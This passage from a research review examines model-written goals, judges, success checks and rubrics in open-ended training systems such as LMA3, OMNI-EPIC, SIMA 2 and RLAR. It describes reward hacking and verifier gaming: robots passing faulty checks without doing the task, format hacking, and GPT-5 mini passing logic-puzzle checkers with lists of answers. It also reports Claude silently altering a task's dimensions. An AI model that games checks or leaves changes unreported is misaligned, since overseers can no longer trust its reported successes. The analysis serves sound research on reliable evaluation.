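Colas and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 100 trajectories, of which 56 were true successes and 44 were true failures. The judge got 9% of each group wrong, missing about five successes and crediting about four failures. Because there were only 44 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of false credits is wide, from about 4% to 21%.

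Even if the rate is exactly 9%, the share of credited successes that are false depends on how often the agent truly succeeds. If p is the true success rate, the share is

$$\frac{0.09\,(1-p)}{0.91\,p + 0.09\,(1-p)}$$

| True success rate | True successes credited, per 1,000 attempts | Failures credited, per 1,000 attempts | Share of credits that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 455 | 45 | 9% |
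| 20% | 182 | 72 | 28% |
| 5% | 46 | 86 | 65% |
| 1% | 9 | 89 | 91% |

The same judge is therefore reliable on easy goals but misleading on hard ones, and any credit it gives for an impossible goal is false. This matters because an agent should move on to harder goals as it improves.

Repeated attempts make a false credit more likely. If an agent fails ten times and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false credit is 1 − 0.91^10, or 61%, and after 50 failures it is 99%. Real errors are probably not independent. Colas and colleagues ran the judge at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely answer, so identical records should nearly always get the same verdict. Errors may also cluster on certain goals. In the extreme case, where the judge always credits failures on 9% of goals and never on the rest, further attempts would not raise the 9% chance that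 a goal gets a false credit, but the agent could not learn the falsely credited goals from the judge's verdicts.

A false description passes LMA3's double check only if ChatGPT makes the mistake twice, first as relabeller and then as judge. The second check should help, but less than a check by a different model, because a model may misread the same passage twice. Ding had people examine relabelled goals for web tasks. They rated 5.9% invalid when one model had approved the goals, 4.4% when the same model had approved them twice, and 2.9% when two different models had to agree. Each rate comes from fewer than 170 examples, so even the gap between 5.9% and 2.9% could be due to chance. Accepting goals regardless of the models' confidence had a larger effect, raising the share of invalid goals to 15%.

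False credits also do more harm than missed successes, because they train the agent to repeat a failure. After a missed success, the agent only has to try again. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) flipped rewards at random while training agents with relabelling. Performance fell sharply as false credits became more common, but the agents tolerated missed successes much better. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports a similar result in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where agents given an extra reward with false credits learned more slowly than an agent without it.

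A designer can make a judge stricter, but it will then miss more successes. *VLAW* (2026) describes a model that judged videos of a robot and counted too many failed runs as successes when asked for a plain yes or no. Counting a run as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these errors in a set of 40 hand-labelled runs.

### Why short sequences are suspect

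LMA3's memory keeps the shortest sequence credited with achieving each goal. This is sensible if the credits are correct, because a shorter solution wastes fewer steps. If the judge makes mistakes, this rule probably favours sequences that were wrongly credited, although nobody has measured the effect in LMA3.

Suppose a goal takes at least six actions, but the judge wrongly credits a four-action sequence. If the agent stores that sequence, no working sequence can ever replace it, because all of them are longer. Once the agent has found the shortest working sequence, only a false credit can displace it. Keeping the shortest sequence does remove false credits that are longer than a known solution, so the errors that survive are the short ones. More practice therefore gives the judge more chances to make a lasting error.

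Timing errors have the same effect. The stored sequence ends at the step where the agent supposedly reached the goal. If ChatGPT names too early a step, the sequence stops before the job is done and is also shorter than the correct one. The relabeller's prompt includes worked examples for ChatGPT to imitate, and one of them contains this error. The player slices a potato at step 85, but the example answer gives step 84 for "find a knife and use it to cut a potato", so a sequence that ended there would leave the potato whole. In another example answer, the player cooks an onion and then cuts a bell pepper, although the record shows that the player sliced the pepper before the onion went into the oven.

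Mistakes in the memory can spread, because the goal generator builds new goals out of stored ones. If 9% of the stored sequences didn't work, and the errors were independent, there would be a 69% chance (0.91^4) that all four sequences in a plan with four subgoals would work.

### Goals that shrink to fit the behaviour

Some of LMA3's successes are misleading even though the judge made no mistake. One goal the agent discovered was "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer". This sounds ambitious but requires only one action. If the agent put the knife in the drawer, the judge is right to give credit, even if the rest of the kitchen is still untidy. Another discovered goal was to "choose to place an ingredient on a dining chair instead of the counter". This describes a deliberate choice, but the agent may well have put the ingredient there at random.

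In LMA3, the agent acts first and ChatGPT then finds a goal that matches what it did, whereas in the boat race the goal was fixed and the agent found an unwanted way to satisfy it. Relabelling is meant to work this way, and the agent does learn how to put a knife in a drawer. The list of goals becomes misleading when someone reads it as a list of skills and concludes that the agent can tidy a kitchen. In the basic version of the relabeller's prompt, ChatGPT is asked for the "most interesting, impressive, novel or creative goals" that the player achieved, which encourages descriptions like tidying a kitchen.

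The judge's error rate cannot reveal this problem, because these verdicts are correct. Ding's system has two rules that help somewhat. The record must support everything a new goal implies, and the new goal must be about as complex as the original. The second rule would stop a system from replacing a request to tidy the whole kitchen with the goal of putting away one knife. LMA3 has no comparable rule, since its relabeller can ignore the goal the agent was pursuing.

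### When the judge also grades mastery

An agent that chooses its own goals is hard to test because nobody has decided what it should learn. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that it has "no objective evaluation set". If the agent became expert at arranging cutlery but never learned to cook, it would not have failed any assigned task. Colas and colleagues call their 69 test goals a minimal requirement, and most of the other 9,000 or so goals remain untested.

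To measure mastery of the discovered goals, the researchers sampled 200 from each agent, had the agent attempt them, and used the same judge to grade the attempts. This judge had also helped decide which goals entered the agent's repertoire. The kitchen is deterministic, so replaying a stored sequence of actions produces the same events, and at temperature 0 the judge is likely to reach the same verdict. If the judge wrongly credited the agent with a goal during training, that error will therefore tend to be counted as mastery in the evaluation.

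For example, suppose 30% of an agent's stored sequences do not work. A judge with the same error rates but independent errors would pass about 66% of the sequences (0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.09). The original judge could pass nearly 100%. Eureka's fitness score also graded its own selections, but it was a fixed program that anyone could check against the task description. LMA3 has thousands of goals with no written test apart from the judge's prompt. In OMNI-EPIC, a later system, a model also writes the environment, so people fix even less in advance.

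People could check the memory directly by replaying a random sample of stored sequences and deciding whether each one achieves its goal. Colas and colleagues used human labels to test the judge, but they do not report checking the memory this way.

### Choosing goals by expected progress

An agent with thousands of goals also needs a curriculum, a rule for deciding what to practise next. LMA3's goal generator prompts ChatGPT for goals that are new, interesting or creative, on the theory that a language model roughly captures human interests. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) gives a reason in its title to be cautious about that theory. LMA3 also does not track how well the agent does on each goal, which Colas and colleagues list as something to improve.

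More recent systems use learning progress, the change in an agent's success rate on a goal. The rate does not change much on goals that the agent has mastered, or on goals that are far too hard, so practice goes to the goals in between. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, estimate it as

$$\text{progress}(g) = \lvert C_{t}(g) - C_{t-N}(g) \rvert$$

where C is the predicted chance of success on goal g, now and N updates earlier. Taking the absolute value means that goals the agent is forgetting also get more practice.

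Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in a text world with 25,000 goals, 80% of which were impossible. Only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore, the hardest kind of task. In 500,000 episodes, an agent could attempt each goal about 20 times on average, which is too few to measure progress on every goal separately. MAGELLAN therefore trains a small language model to predict success from the text of the goal, so that an attempt at one goal also updates the predictions for similar ones. Among the methods that didn't rely on a person to group the goals beforehand, only MAGELLAN succeeded at least 90% of the time on every kind of achievable goal. A simpler method that was given such groups learned faster than MAGELLAN, mainly because it could discard the impossible goals together.

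Past progress cannot help an agent choose among goals that it has never reached, since they all show zero. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, address this with forecasts from a language model. Before training, the model estimates which goals would help the agent learn which others. The main part of the curriculum then gives each goal m a priority of

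$$\lvert \text{progress}(m) \rvert^{\rho}\,\big[\,w(m) + \alpha D(m)\,\big]$$

Here w is the goal's own importance, D is the forecast benefit to other goals the agent has not yet mastered, α sets how much that benefit counts, and ρ sets how strongly differences in progress affect the choice. The agent spends a smaller part of its practice on goals that look ready to learn because it can already do related ones.

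The tests used 256 written goals in Craftax, a game similar to Crafter. When the target was to collect 64 pieces of wood, the curriculum had the agent practise collecting smaller amounts first. The table gives average success over five runs after about 1.5 billion steps. Results varied a lot between runs.

| Target | Progress alone | Progress and forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
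| Collect 64 wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the forecasts mainly sped up learning. Agents that practised only the target ended with no success on any of the four. When all 256 goals counted equally, the forecasts made no lasting difference to an ordinary agent, but they helped an agent that could use behaviour it had learned for other goals, raising its average success from 25.5% to 31.3%.

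Gaven and colleagues and Pappalardo and colleagues both relied on exact success checks built into the simulated world, so a bad forecast could waste practice but could not cause a failure to be counted as a success. With a judge like LMA3's, a goal would also appear to show learning progress if the judge wrongly credited the agent with success more and more often.

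## OMNI-EPIC and SIMA 2: a model that sets the task and judges success

LMA3's agent invented its own goals, but people had built the kitchen it practised in. In OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 system from Imperial College London, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute, language models also write the code for the world, the reward and the success check. In SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in late 2025, one Gemini model sets tasks in video games and another scores videos of the attempts, so neither the tasks nor the scoring needs to be written as code.

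### One task through the loop

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated R2D2 robot that can drive forwards or backwards, turn and jump. One of its first tasks was to cross a bridge with moving segments.

OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of tasks that robots have learned or failed to learn. Each entry has an English description and a program. The archive starts with three seed tasks, one of which is to cross a bridge with gaps. For each new task, the system picks an archived task at random and retrieves the ones most similar to it, up to five learned and five failed. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, uses these to propose a task that should be both learnable and interesting. In one case it described two platforms 20 metres apart, joined by five coloured segments that move up and down every two seconds, slightly out of step.

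Claude then writes the program, which builds the world, computes the reward, determines when an attempt ends and tests for success. If the program crashes, Claude receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. The bridge description made each segment 3 metres long, which would have left 2 metres of the crossing uncovered. Claude corrected this in the program by making the segments 3.4 metres long, but didn't mention the change.

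Next, GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is interesting. If not, the system discards it. Otherwise a robot trains on the task for two million steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. Training starts from the policy for the most similar task already learned. In the bridge task, the robot earns a reward for every step it stays up and for getting closer to the far platform. The success check tests only whether the robot has reached that platform.

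The robot learned to cross, so the system added the task to the archive as a success. It later combined this task with the seed task to make a bridge with both gaps and moving segments. A robot that started from the policy for the first bridge learned to cross the combined bridge too.

If a robot fails, a model rewrites the program, for example by changing the reward or simplifying the world, and the robot trains again. The published settings allow one rewrite. After a second failure, the task enters the archive as failed, and it also influences later proposals. For instance, after a robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks did not involve pushing.

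### Sixteen tasks learned

Faldor and colleagues ran the full system five times. In the run they describe in most detail, robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and GPT-4o rejected one as uninteresting. Across 25 tasks and five repetitions, robots that started from earlier policies had a median success rate of 63.2%, compared with 36.8% for robots that started from scratch, although the confidence intervals overlap.

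The choice of examples in the prompt also seems to matter. When the system drew examples from the archive at random instead of choosing similar ones, robots learned only 5 tasks. When the prompt left out failed examples, they learned 7, partly because the model kept proposing tasks like those that had already failed. Each comparison uses single runs, so chance may explain part of the differences.

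All of these figures depend on success checks that a language model wrote. To test the checks, Faldor and colleagues showed 50 people videos of the robots with the task descriptions and asked whether each robot had succeeded. People agreed with the checks 72.7% of the time.

The 72.7% agreement rate is limited evidence that the checks are accurate. In the run described above, the checks passed 16 of the 22 tasks that robots trained on, also 72.7%. If the videos had the same mix, a participant who answered "yes" every time would have agreed with the checks just as often. Some of the disagreement may also come from participants' mistakes, since they earned 25 cents per response and saw only a video. The rate also does not show how many disagreements were false successes, which did more harm than missed successes in the experiments described in the LMA3 section.

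### Why the check is code

A model that looks at pictures could judge tasks that are hard to check in code, such as tidying a room or doing a backflip. In preliminary tests, Faldor and colleagues gave a model one snapshot per second, the task description and the program, and asked whether the robot had succeeded. The models of the time were not accurate enough, so the published system uses code to judge success. The researchers expected image-reading judges to become good enough later.

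A success check written in code can use exact values from the simulator, for example to compare a robot's position with a platform's, without the risk of misreading a blurry image. But it tests only the conditions the model anticipated when writing it. The prompt for the image-reading judge also instructed the model to fail any task whose world made success impossible. A check in code has no equivalent safeguard, because the same model has just written the world and presumably writes the check as if the two match.

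### Does keeping the check out of training protect it?

OMNI-EPIC's programs contain a reward and a success check. The check can be much simpler than the reward, as Eureka's fitness score was. Faldor and colleagues argue that the check is "less susceptible to reward hacking" because it does not affect how the agent learns.

One of their programs shows how this separation can help. The task is to push a cube into a target zone on a platform. The robot earns 1 for every step it stays on the platform, more for moving the cube closer, and a bonus of 10 when the cube enters the zone, which ends the attempt. With the discount factor of 0.997 that Faldor and colleagues used, staying on the platform indefinitely is worth up to

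$$\frac{1}{1-0.997} \approx 333$$

Unless the attempt is nearly over, the robot therefore earns the most reward by pushing the cube to the edge of the zone and stopping. The check measures the distance from the cube to the zone, so it would fail a robot that did this. The robot gains nothing in training by exploiting errors in the check, and the fault in the reward need not also be in the check.

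In a second version of the task, set in an open arena, the separation gives no protection because Claude wrote the reward and the check in one program, and both use the same faulty function. The function is supposed to measure the distance from the cube to the target zone, but it measures the distance from the robot to the zone. A robot that drives into the zone without the cube therefore earns a bonus of 5 at every step and passes the check.

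Other printed checks are also easier to pass than the tasks they are meant to test:

| Task | What the check tests | An easy way to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Push a cube into a zone (platform) | The cube is within 3 metres of the zone's centre | None obvious |
| Push a cube into a zone (arena) | The robot is within 3 metres of the zone's centre | Leave the cube behind |
| Push a box to a wall, climb onto it and jump on top of the wall | The robot is touching the wall | Drive around the box and bump into the wall |
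| Start a chain reaction of dominoes | At least one domino is falling | Knock over one domino |

The reward for the wall task has the same fault as its check. It adds 10 each time the robot makes new contact with the wall, so the robot can collect it repeatedly by backing off and bumping into the wall again.

The code allows these shortcuts, but a robot may not find them. Training makes them more likely when the reward favors the same behavior that the faulty check accepts, as it does in the arena and at the wall. The check does not affect learning within a single training run on a single program, but over the whole loop it determines which policies later robots start from, which tasks are presented to the model as learned, and which programs the model rewrites.

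This creates a selection effect that Eureka did not have, because it used one human-written fitness score per task. In OMNI-EPIC, each task comes with a new check, and tasks with lenient checks are more likely to enter the archive as successes. Suppose that 20 of every 100 checks pass whatever the robot does, and that robots truly learn half of the other 80 tasks. The archive then gains 20 false successes and 40 real ones, so a third of its successes are false, although only a fifth of the checks were faulty. When the system rewrites a failed task, it can replace the check as well as the reward, since both are in the same program, so a task that failed a sound check may then get a lenient one. If the system rewrites the 40 failed tasks and the same odds apply, the archive gains another 8 false successes and 16 real ones.

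A false success can mislead the next proposal. If the archive lists pushing a cube as learned, the model may propose something harder that builds on it, and the new robot will start from a policy that ignores the cube. Checks that are too strict can record false failures. In a task about kicking a ball into a moving goal, the check passes only while the ball is within 10 centimetres of the goal line. If the check runs after the ball has rolled on through the goal, it records a failure, and the system may avoid a skill the robot has.

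### Interestingness as a proxy

An open-ended system also needs a way to avoid tasks that an agent can learn but nobody would care about, since these have endless variations. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), the forerunner of OMNI-EPIC, gives the example of an agent that keeps learning to rearrange silverware in slightly new ways. A curriculum based on learning progress would still select these tasks, because the agent is getting better at each new arrangement.

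Earlier researchers tried to define interestingness with formulas, and each formula had a loophole. If a system rewards novelty, an agent can produce many solutions that differ only superficially. Another measure, called regret, compares the best known result on a task with the average result, because a large gap suggests room for improvement. But a game that gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails on a coin toss has a best result of 1 and an average of 0.5, and that gap never closes because there is nothing to learn. Zhang and colleagues describe such failures with Goodhart's law, which holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

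They proposed asking a language model instead, because its training text is full of people writing about what they find interesting or boring. The learning-progress curriculum gives each task a weight. The model then reads what the agent can already do and labels the remaining tasks as interesting or boring. The system multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.

The main test used a version of the game Crafter with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring, repetitive ones such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 extremely hard ones. If agents progressed equally on all the interesting and boring tasks and not at all on the hard ones, choosing tasks by learning progress alone would give the interesting ones 14% of the practice. Correct labels from the model would raise that share to more than 99%. Agents trained using the model's labels did better than agents whose tasks were chosen by learning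 progress alone or at random.

This result shows that the model can detect repetition, which a formula for learning progress cannot. It is weaker evidence that the model can judge interestingness in general, because Zhang and colleagues decided which tasks were interesting and included examples of such choices in the prompt. Their division would also not suit some purposes, such as the Craftax experiment by Pappalardo and colleagues, in which agents learned to collect 64 pieces of wood by first practising smaller amounts. A rule that treats such variations as boring would have removed almost all of that practice.

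OMNI-EPIC's test is much looser. GPT-4o may call a task interesting for any of these reasons: it is novel, surprising, fun to watch, useful to people or not too easy. Claude's prompt for proposing tasks contains a similar list, so GPT-4o mostly sees tasks written to meet its criteria. Unsurprisingly, GPT-4o rejected only one of 23.

In a longer run, Faldor and colleagues skipped training and assumed that robots would learn every task. The run produced 200 rounds of varied proposals, including a dodgeball arena and a busy restaurant. The variations they call interesting include tasks that differ in the number of objects to fetch or the time allowed, though those tasks also have different settings. OMNI had treated purely numerical variations as boring.

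The robot cannot pick anything up, so it also could not do many of the proposed tasks. One was to carry bricks, metal and planks to the right bins on a construction site. The program makes the bins solid blocks, so nothing can go inside them, and counts a piece as delivered once the robot has touched the piece and the piece has touched its bin. The idea may well be interesting, but the program implements a different task, and judging whether the idea is interesting does not reveal the difference.

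Interestingness alone was a poor criterion for choosing tasks. When Faldor and colleagues removed the instruction to propose learnable tasks and asked the model for rich, engaging worlds instead, robots learned none of the tasks.

The measure of success had a related problem. Faldor and colleagues counted the tasks that robots solved and that a model rated as interesting, and OMNI-EPIC scored higher than a version with no interestingness test. A system that uses a model to filter its tasks has an advantage when the score depends partly on another model's ratings. But the result does not rest entirely on this advantage, since OMNI-EPIC also did better on an older count that ignores interestingness, and its long run produced more varied tasks.

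Asking a model closes some of the loopholes in the formulas, because a model can recognise the twentieth arrangement of the same cutlery as trivial. But its verdict is still a proxy for what people would find worthwhile, and it is harder to inspect than a formula. Anyone can work out from the definition of regret that it will favour coin tosses, but the only way to find a model's blind spots is to collect its verdicts and examine them. Neither system optimised hard against the verdicts. OMNI-EPIC stopped at the first task that passed, rather than searching thousands of candidates for the one that GPT-4o would rate highest. It is unknown how well the verdicts would match people's judgements under such a search.

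### SIMA 2: scoring the video

Commercial games rarely let outside software read their internal state, so code has little data for checking whether a task succeeded. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. The agent is a small Gemini model trained further on recordings of people playing and on tasks with success checks.

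To improve in a new game without human demonstrations, the agent goes through a loop:

1. A Gemini model looks at the current situation and sets a task that should be achievable from there.
2. The agent attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and scores it from 0 to 100 with a rubric, which covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
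4. The agent trains on its own scored attempts, and the loop starts again.

The task setter can also use the agent's scores on different skills to assign more practice on the weak ones. In ASKA, a Viking survival game absent from the agent's earlier training, the agent initially struggled with the crafting menu. The task setter assigned more practice with the menu, and the agent eventually learned to use it.

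A model can be useful as a judge even if it cannot do the task. Recognising that a campfire has gone out, for example, is easier than working out which keys to press to put it out. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Pro succeeded at only 7.0% of the team's tasks in its training games and research environments.

The SIMA Team first tested the loop on a fixed set of ASKA tasks, such as gathering berries, extinguishing a campfire and opening a particular menu. At the start, the agent scored 50 or more on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training, it scored at least 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for hours.

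As in LMA3's test of mastery, the judge that supplied the training signal also graded the result, so its errors could have counted as improvement. The rubric also penalises unnecessary actions, which further weakens the comparison with people. A person who looks around before picking the berries may score lower than an agent that goes straight to them, even though both complete the task.

The SIMA Team wrote the rubric by adjusting the prompt until the judge's scores matched people's preferences between pairs of videos. The report describes the set of videos as small and gives no figure for how often the judge agrees with people, on those pairs or on new ones. OMNI-EPIC does report a figure, though a modest one, of 72.7%.

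To compare SIMA 2 with its predecessor in ASKA, the team also used programs that detect success by reading text on the screen. Such a program could check whether a menu is open, but could not easily detect whether the agent had moved closer to a rain collector. Earlier versions of these programs passed a task as soon as the right text appeared. The team now requires the text to stay on screen for several seconds where this makes sense, and on some tasks it also limits how much the agent may do afterwards. Running such checks on the improved agent would have shown whether its gains carried over to a test it had not trained on.

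The agent's progress in the game is better evidence. ASKA has a technology tree, in which players must make simple things before they can make advanced ones. After training on tasks that Gemini set, the improved agent followed a person's instructions and got much further through the tree than the original SIMA 2, building a shelter within an hour. Lenient judging could not have produced the shelter, so the loop did teach the agent something real, though this does not show that every task with a passing score was a true success.

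The team also ran the loop in worlds made by Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates an explorable scene from a description or picture. The agent practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks, which took place in natural landscapes it had not practised in, so it is unlikely that the agent had only memorised particular scenes. But the same judge scored the test tasks, so the agent could still have learned a habit that the judge overrates in every scene.

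A generated world also lacks a safeguard that ordinary simulators have, a separate record of what the world contains. NetHack's program recorded where the real oracle was, so researchers could repair the check that a hallucinating agent had gamed. Genie 3 has no such record of where the lollipop is, so success can be judged only from the picture. If the agent's movements led Genie 3 to draw a lollipop where there had been none, it would be hard to say whether the agent had found one.

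### After SIMA 2

*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, August 2026) still presents SIMA 2 as Google DeepMind's general game-playing agent. It describes planned research in EVE Online, a space game that thousands of people play in one shared universe, where agents would have to keep learning and plan over weeks or months. A judge that scores a short video would be little help with plans that long, because the first moves may look pointless until much later.

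In October, Knudsen (2026) reported in *Googles nye KI-agenter fullførte Minecraft på egen hånd* that new Google agents had completed Minecraft on their own. SIMA 2 had succeeded in at least some attempts at 26 of 50 kinds of Minecraft task. The same month, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a successor to Genie 3 with sound, more advanced physics and steering by Gemini models.

### Safety when nobody knows the next task

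OMNI and OMNI-EPIC both acknowledge that open-ended learning has risks of its own, and cite a 2020 paper by Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman on the tension between control and creativity in such systems. People build an open-ended system to get tasks they would not have thought of, so they cannot review the tasks in advance. Tighter restrictions on what the system may propose also reduce what they gain from it.

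OMNI-EPIC prompts Claude to ensure that its designs "pose no harm to humans and align with human values and ethics". This may keep harmful ideas out of the descriptions, but it does not address the faults in the table above. For example, pushing a cube into a zone is harmless, but the robot that leaves the cube behind exploits an error in the program.

Such errors do little damage because they happen in a simulator. A bad task in PyBullet, the physics simulator that OMNI-EPIC uses, wastes about an hour of computing. Faldor and colleagues eventually want the system to write any code, and to download, modify or create simulators. That would allow a far wider range of tasks, but it would also let a model change the simulator that now contains its mistakes. Google DeepMind has been more cautious about where its agents act. It gave early access to SIMA 2 only to a small group of academics and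 game developers, and the EVE research begins in an offline copy of the game, away from human players.

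## Rubrics and checking code written by models to train language models

When the agent in training is a language model, the state is usually a prompt, the action is an answer, and the reward is a single score for that answer. For some tasks, a program can compute the score by comparing the last number in a maths solution with the known result, or by running code against tests. Researchers call training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Other tasks, such as writing an apology or a summary, need a judge and often a rubric. People cannot write a checker or rubric for each of thousands of tasks, so models increasingly write them.

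The quality of model-written tasks and checking code varies. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* introduces 8,993 model-written tasks, some with a deliberate loophole and some without, along with model-written code to mark the answers. Human reviewers found that 88% of the tasks with a loophole worked reliably as intended, but only 64% of those without one, so tasks with a working loophole were apparently easier to write.

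### RLAR: a grader for each query

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-5 decide how to mark each answer. The system keeps a library of graders, which are functions that take the query, the answer and a reference answer, and return a number. The library starts with one general-purpose reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. For each query, GPT-5 decides whether any grader in the library is suitable, and adds one if none is.

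For a task with a checkable result, GPT-5 lists up to five ways of grading, picks one and writes it in Python. A maths grader might extract the final number and compare it with the reference. A translation grader might compute BLEU, which scores a translation by the short runs of words it shares with the reference. For tasks that depend on taste or nuance, GPT-5 searches Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, for a suitable reward model. It downloads one, writes the code to run it, and adds a description so that it can find the grader again.

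A new grader has to pass a test before it enters the library. For a downloaded model, the test compares GPT-5's description with the model's own documentation. For a program, it analyses and runs the code. As in the grid worlds, a program can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. Feng and colleagues acknowledge a more obvious weakness in the check on downloaded models, which relies on the documentation being accurate. Anyone could publish a poor reward model with an exaggerated description and have it chosen.

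Feng and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on a mixture of maths, coding, translation and conversation. They compared RLAR with several other rewards, including a GPT-5 judge that scored every answer from 0 to 10 and a set of graders that people had chosen for each type of task.

| Reward used in training | Llama: average score | Llama: answer length | Qwen: average score | Qwen: answer length |
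|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.8 | 153 | 29.1 | 1,064 |
| Graders chosen by people | 33.6 | 77 | 44.4 | 693 |
| GPT-5 judge | 39.9 | 203 | 45.9 | 1,462 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 142 | 47.2 | 986 |

RLAR had the highest average for both models, and its model calls used about a fifth as many tokens as the GPT-5 judge's, with a quarter of the computing time. But its lead over the judge is less than two points, and the table doesn't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. One comparison suggests they could vary a lot. For grade-school maths, the human-written grader was the same exact-match test that Feng and colleagues used for the evaluation, yet training on it lowered Llama's score on those problems from 60.5 to 42.4. The reward could hardly have been more accurate, so something else must have affected the result.

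Qwen's large gain should also be read with care, because nearly two-fifths of it comes from the same set of maths problems, where the score rose from 32.0 to 93.7. That score depends on layout as well as arithmetic. The instructions for these problems required four hash signs before the answer, while those for another maths set required the answer in a box. Three versions of Qwen, each trained on a different ready-made reward model, boxed all their answers and scored zero on the first set. Feng and colleagues call this format hacking. The reward models did not account for the instruction, so training did not penalise Qwen for ignoring it.

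The evidence that GPT-5 chooses graders well is somewhat cleaner. In a separate test with 400 prompts, each with one good answer and three worse ones, an agent running on GPT-5.1 picked one of 50 reward models for each prompt. The chosen model clearly preferred the good answer 90.4% of the time. The best single reward model reached 87.2%, and a perfect choice for every prompt would have reached 93.5%.

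### An email that meets every criterion

In a typical rubric method, a model reads the prompt, sometimes with a reference answer, and writes a list of criteria with a weight for each. A judge then decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Splitting the judgement up like this makes each decision easier and leaves a record that a person can read.

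Suppose the prompt is "Write an email to my gym cancelling my membership from 1 March", and a model writes this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Mentions cancelling the membership | 3 |
| Gives the date, 1 March | 3 |
| Is polite | 2 |
| Asks for written confirmation | 2 |

A plain answer, "Please cancel my membership from 1 March. Thank you", meets every criterion except the last and scores 0.8. Another answer reads: "I have loved the classes, but I am thinking of cancelling my membership, perhaps from 1 March. Could you kindly confirm in writing how that would work?" A judge that applies the criteria literally will give this answer 1.0, because it mentions cancelling, gives the date, is polite and asks for something in writing. But it never asks the gym to cancel the membership, so the gym will keep charging.

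Each criterion is reasonable for a cancellation email, but none requires the email to cancel anything. Presumably the model that wrote the rubric left that requirement implicit. A better first criterion would fix this rubric, but someone would have to notice the omission in a training set that may contain thousands of rubrics.

The training method can turn a small flaw of this kind into a strong push. RLAR uses group relative policy optimisation, a common algorithm in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative:

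$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If seven plain emails score 0.8 and one evasive email scores 1.0, the evasive one has an advantage of about 2.6 and the others have about −0.4. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, so the advantages would be the same if the evasive email had scored 0.82. A slight but consistent bias in a judge can therefore influence training as much as a real difference in quality, at least on prompts where the answers are otherwise equally good.

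The RLAR experiments compared RLAR with training on scores from a GPT-5 judge, which used one fixed written rubric for all tasks. A 10 meant a fully correct, faithful and clear answer, and the rubric listed qualities to look for in each type of task. It included conciseness only for summaries. For following instructions, it listed "alignment with intent, completeness". Models trained on the judge's scores wrote answers about a third longer than before training, and more than 40% longer than models trained with RLAR. The base models and training settings were the same in each case, so the difference comes from the reward.

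Longer answers can be better, and the judge's marks did rise, but GPT-5 also gave the marks in the evaluation, the same weakness as in LMA3 and SIMA 2. Translations can also be scored with BLEU. On one set of translations, training Llama on the judge's marks raised the judge's score by 5.2 points and lowered BLEU by 0.7. Training with RLAR, which can write BLEU graders, raised BLEU by 5.7 and lowered the judge's score by 2.4. Each reward improved its own kind of score, so people who know both languages would have to judge which translations were better.

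A bias in a reward model can also spread through a company's products. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. The models in training learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train further models. This habit was harmless and easy to spot, but a preference for confident wording would have been much harder to notice.

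### A list in place of a rule

Programs that check for an exact result can have built-in assumptions about what a correct answer looks like, even though they seem safer than judges because they don't depend on subjective preferences. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and gives each train's direction. The model has to find a short rule that explains the directions, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

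Many different rules can be correct, so the checker cannot compare an answer with a single reference solution. Instead, it applies the proposed rule to the trains in the puzzle and tests whether the resulting directions are correct. A programmer or a language model would naturally write the check this way. But an answer can pass without giving a general rule, by listing the trains individually: train 0 is eastbound, train 4 is eastbound, and so on.

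Helff and colleagues separated the two kinds of answer by marking each one twice, first with the original names and then with all the trains and cars renamed and nothing else changed. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list that refers to train 0 fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first time and failed the second. They used 1,000 puzzles, and the table shows some of the results.

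| Model | Hardest 250 puzzles: solved with a real rule | Hardest 250 puzzles: shortcuts | All 1,000 puzzles: shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
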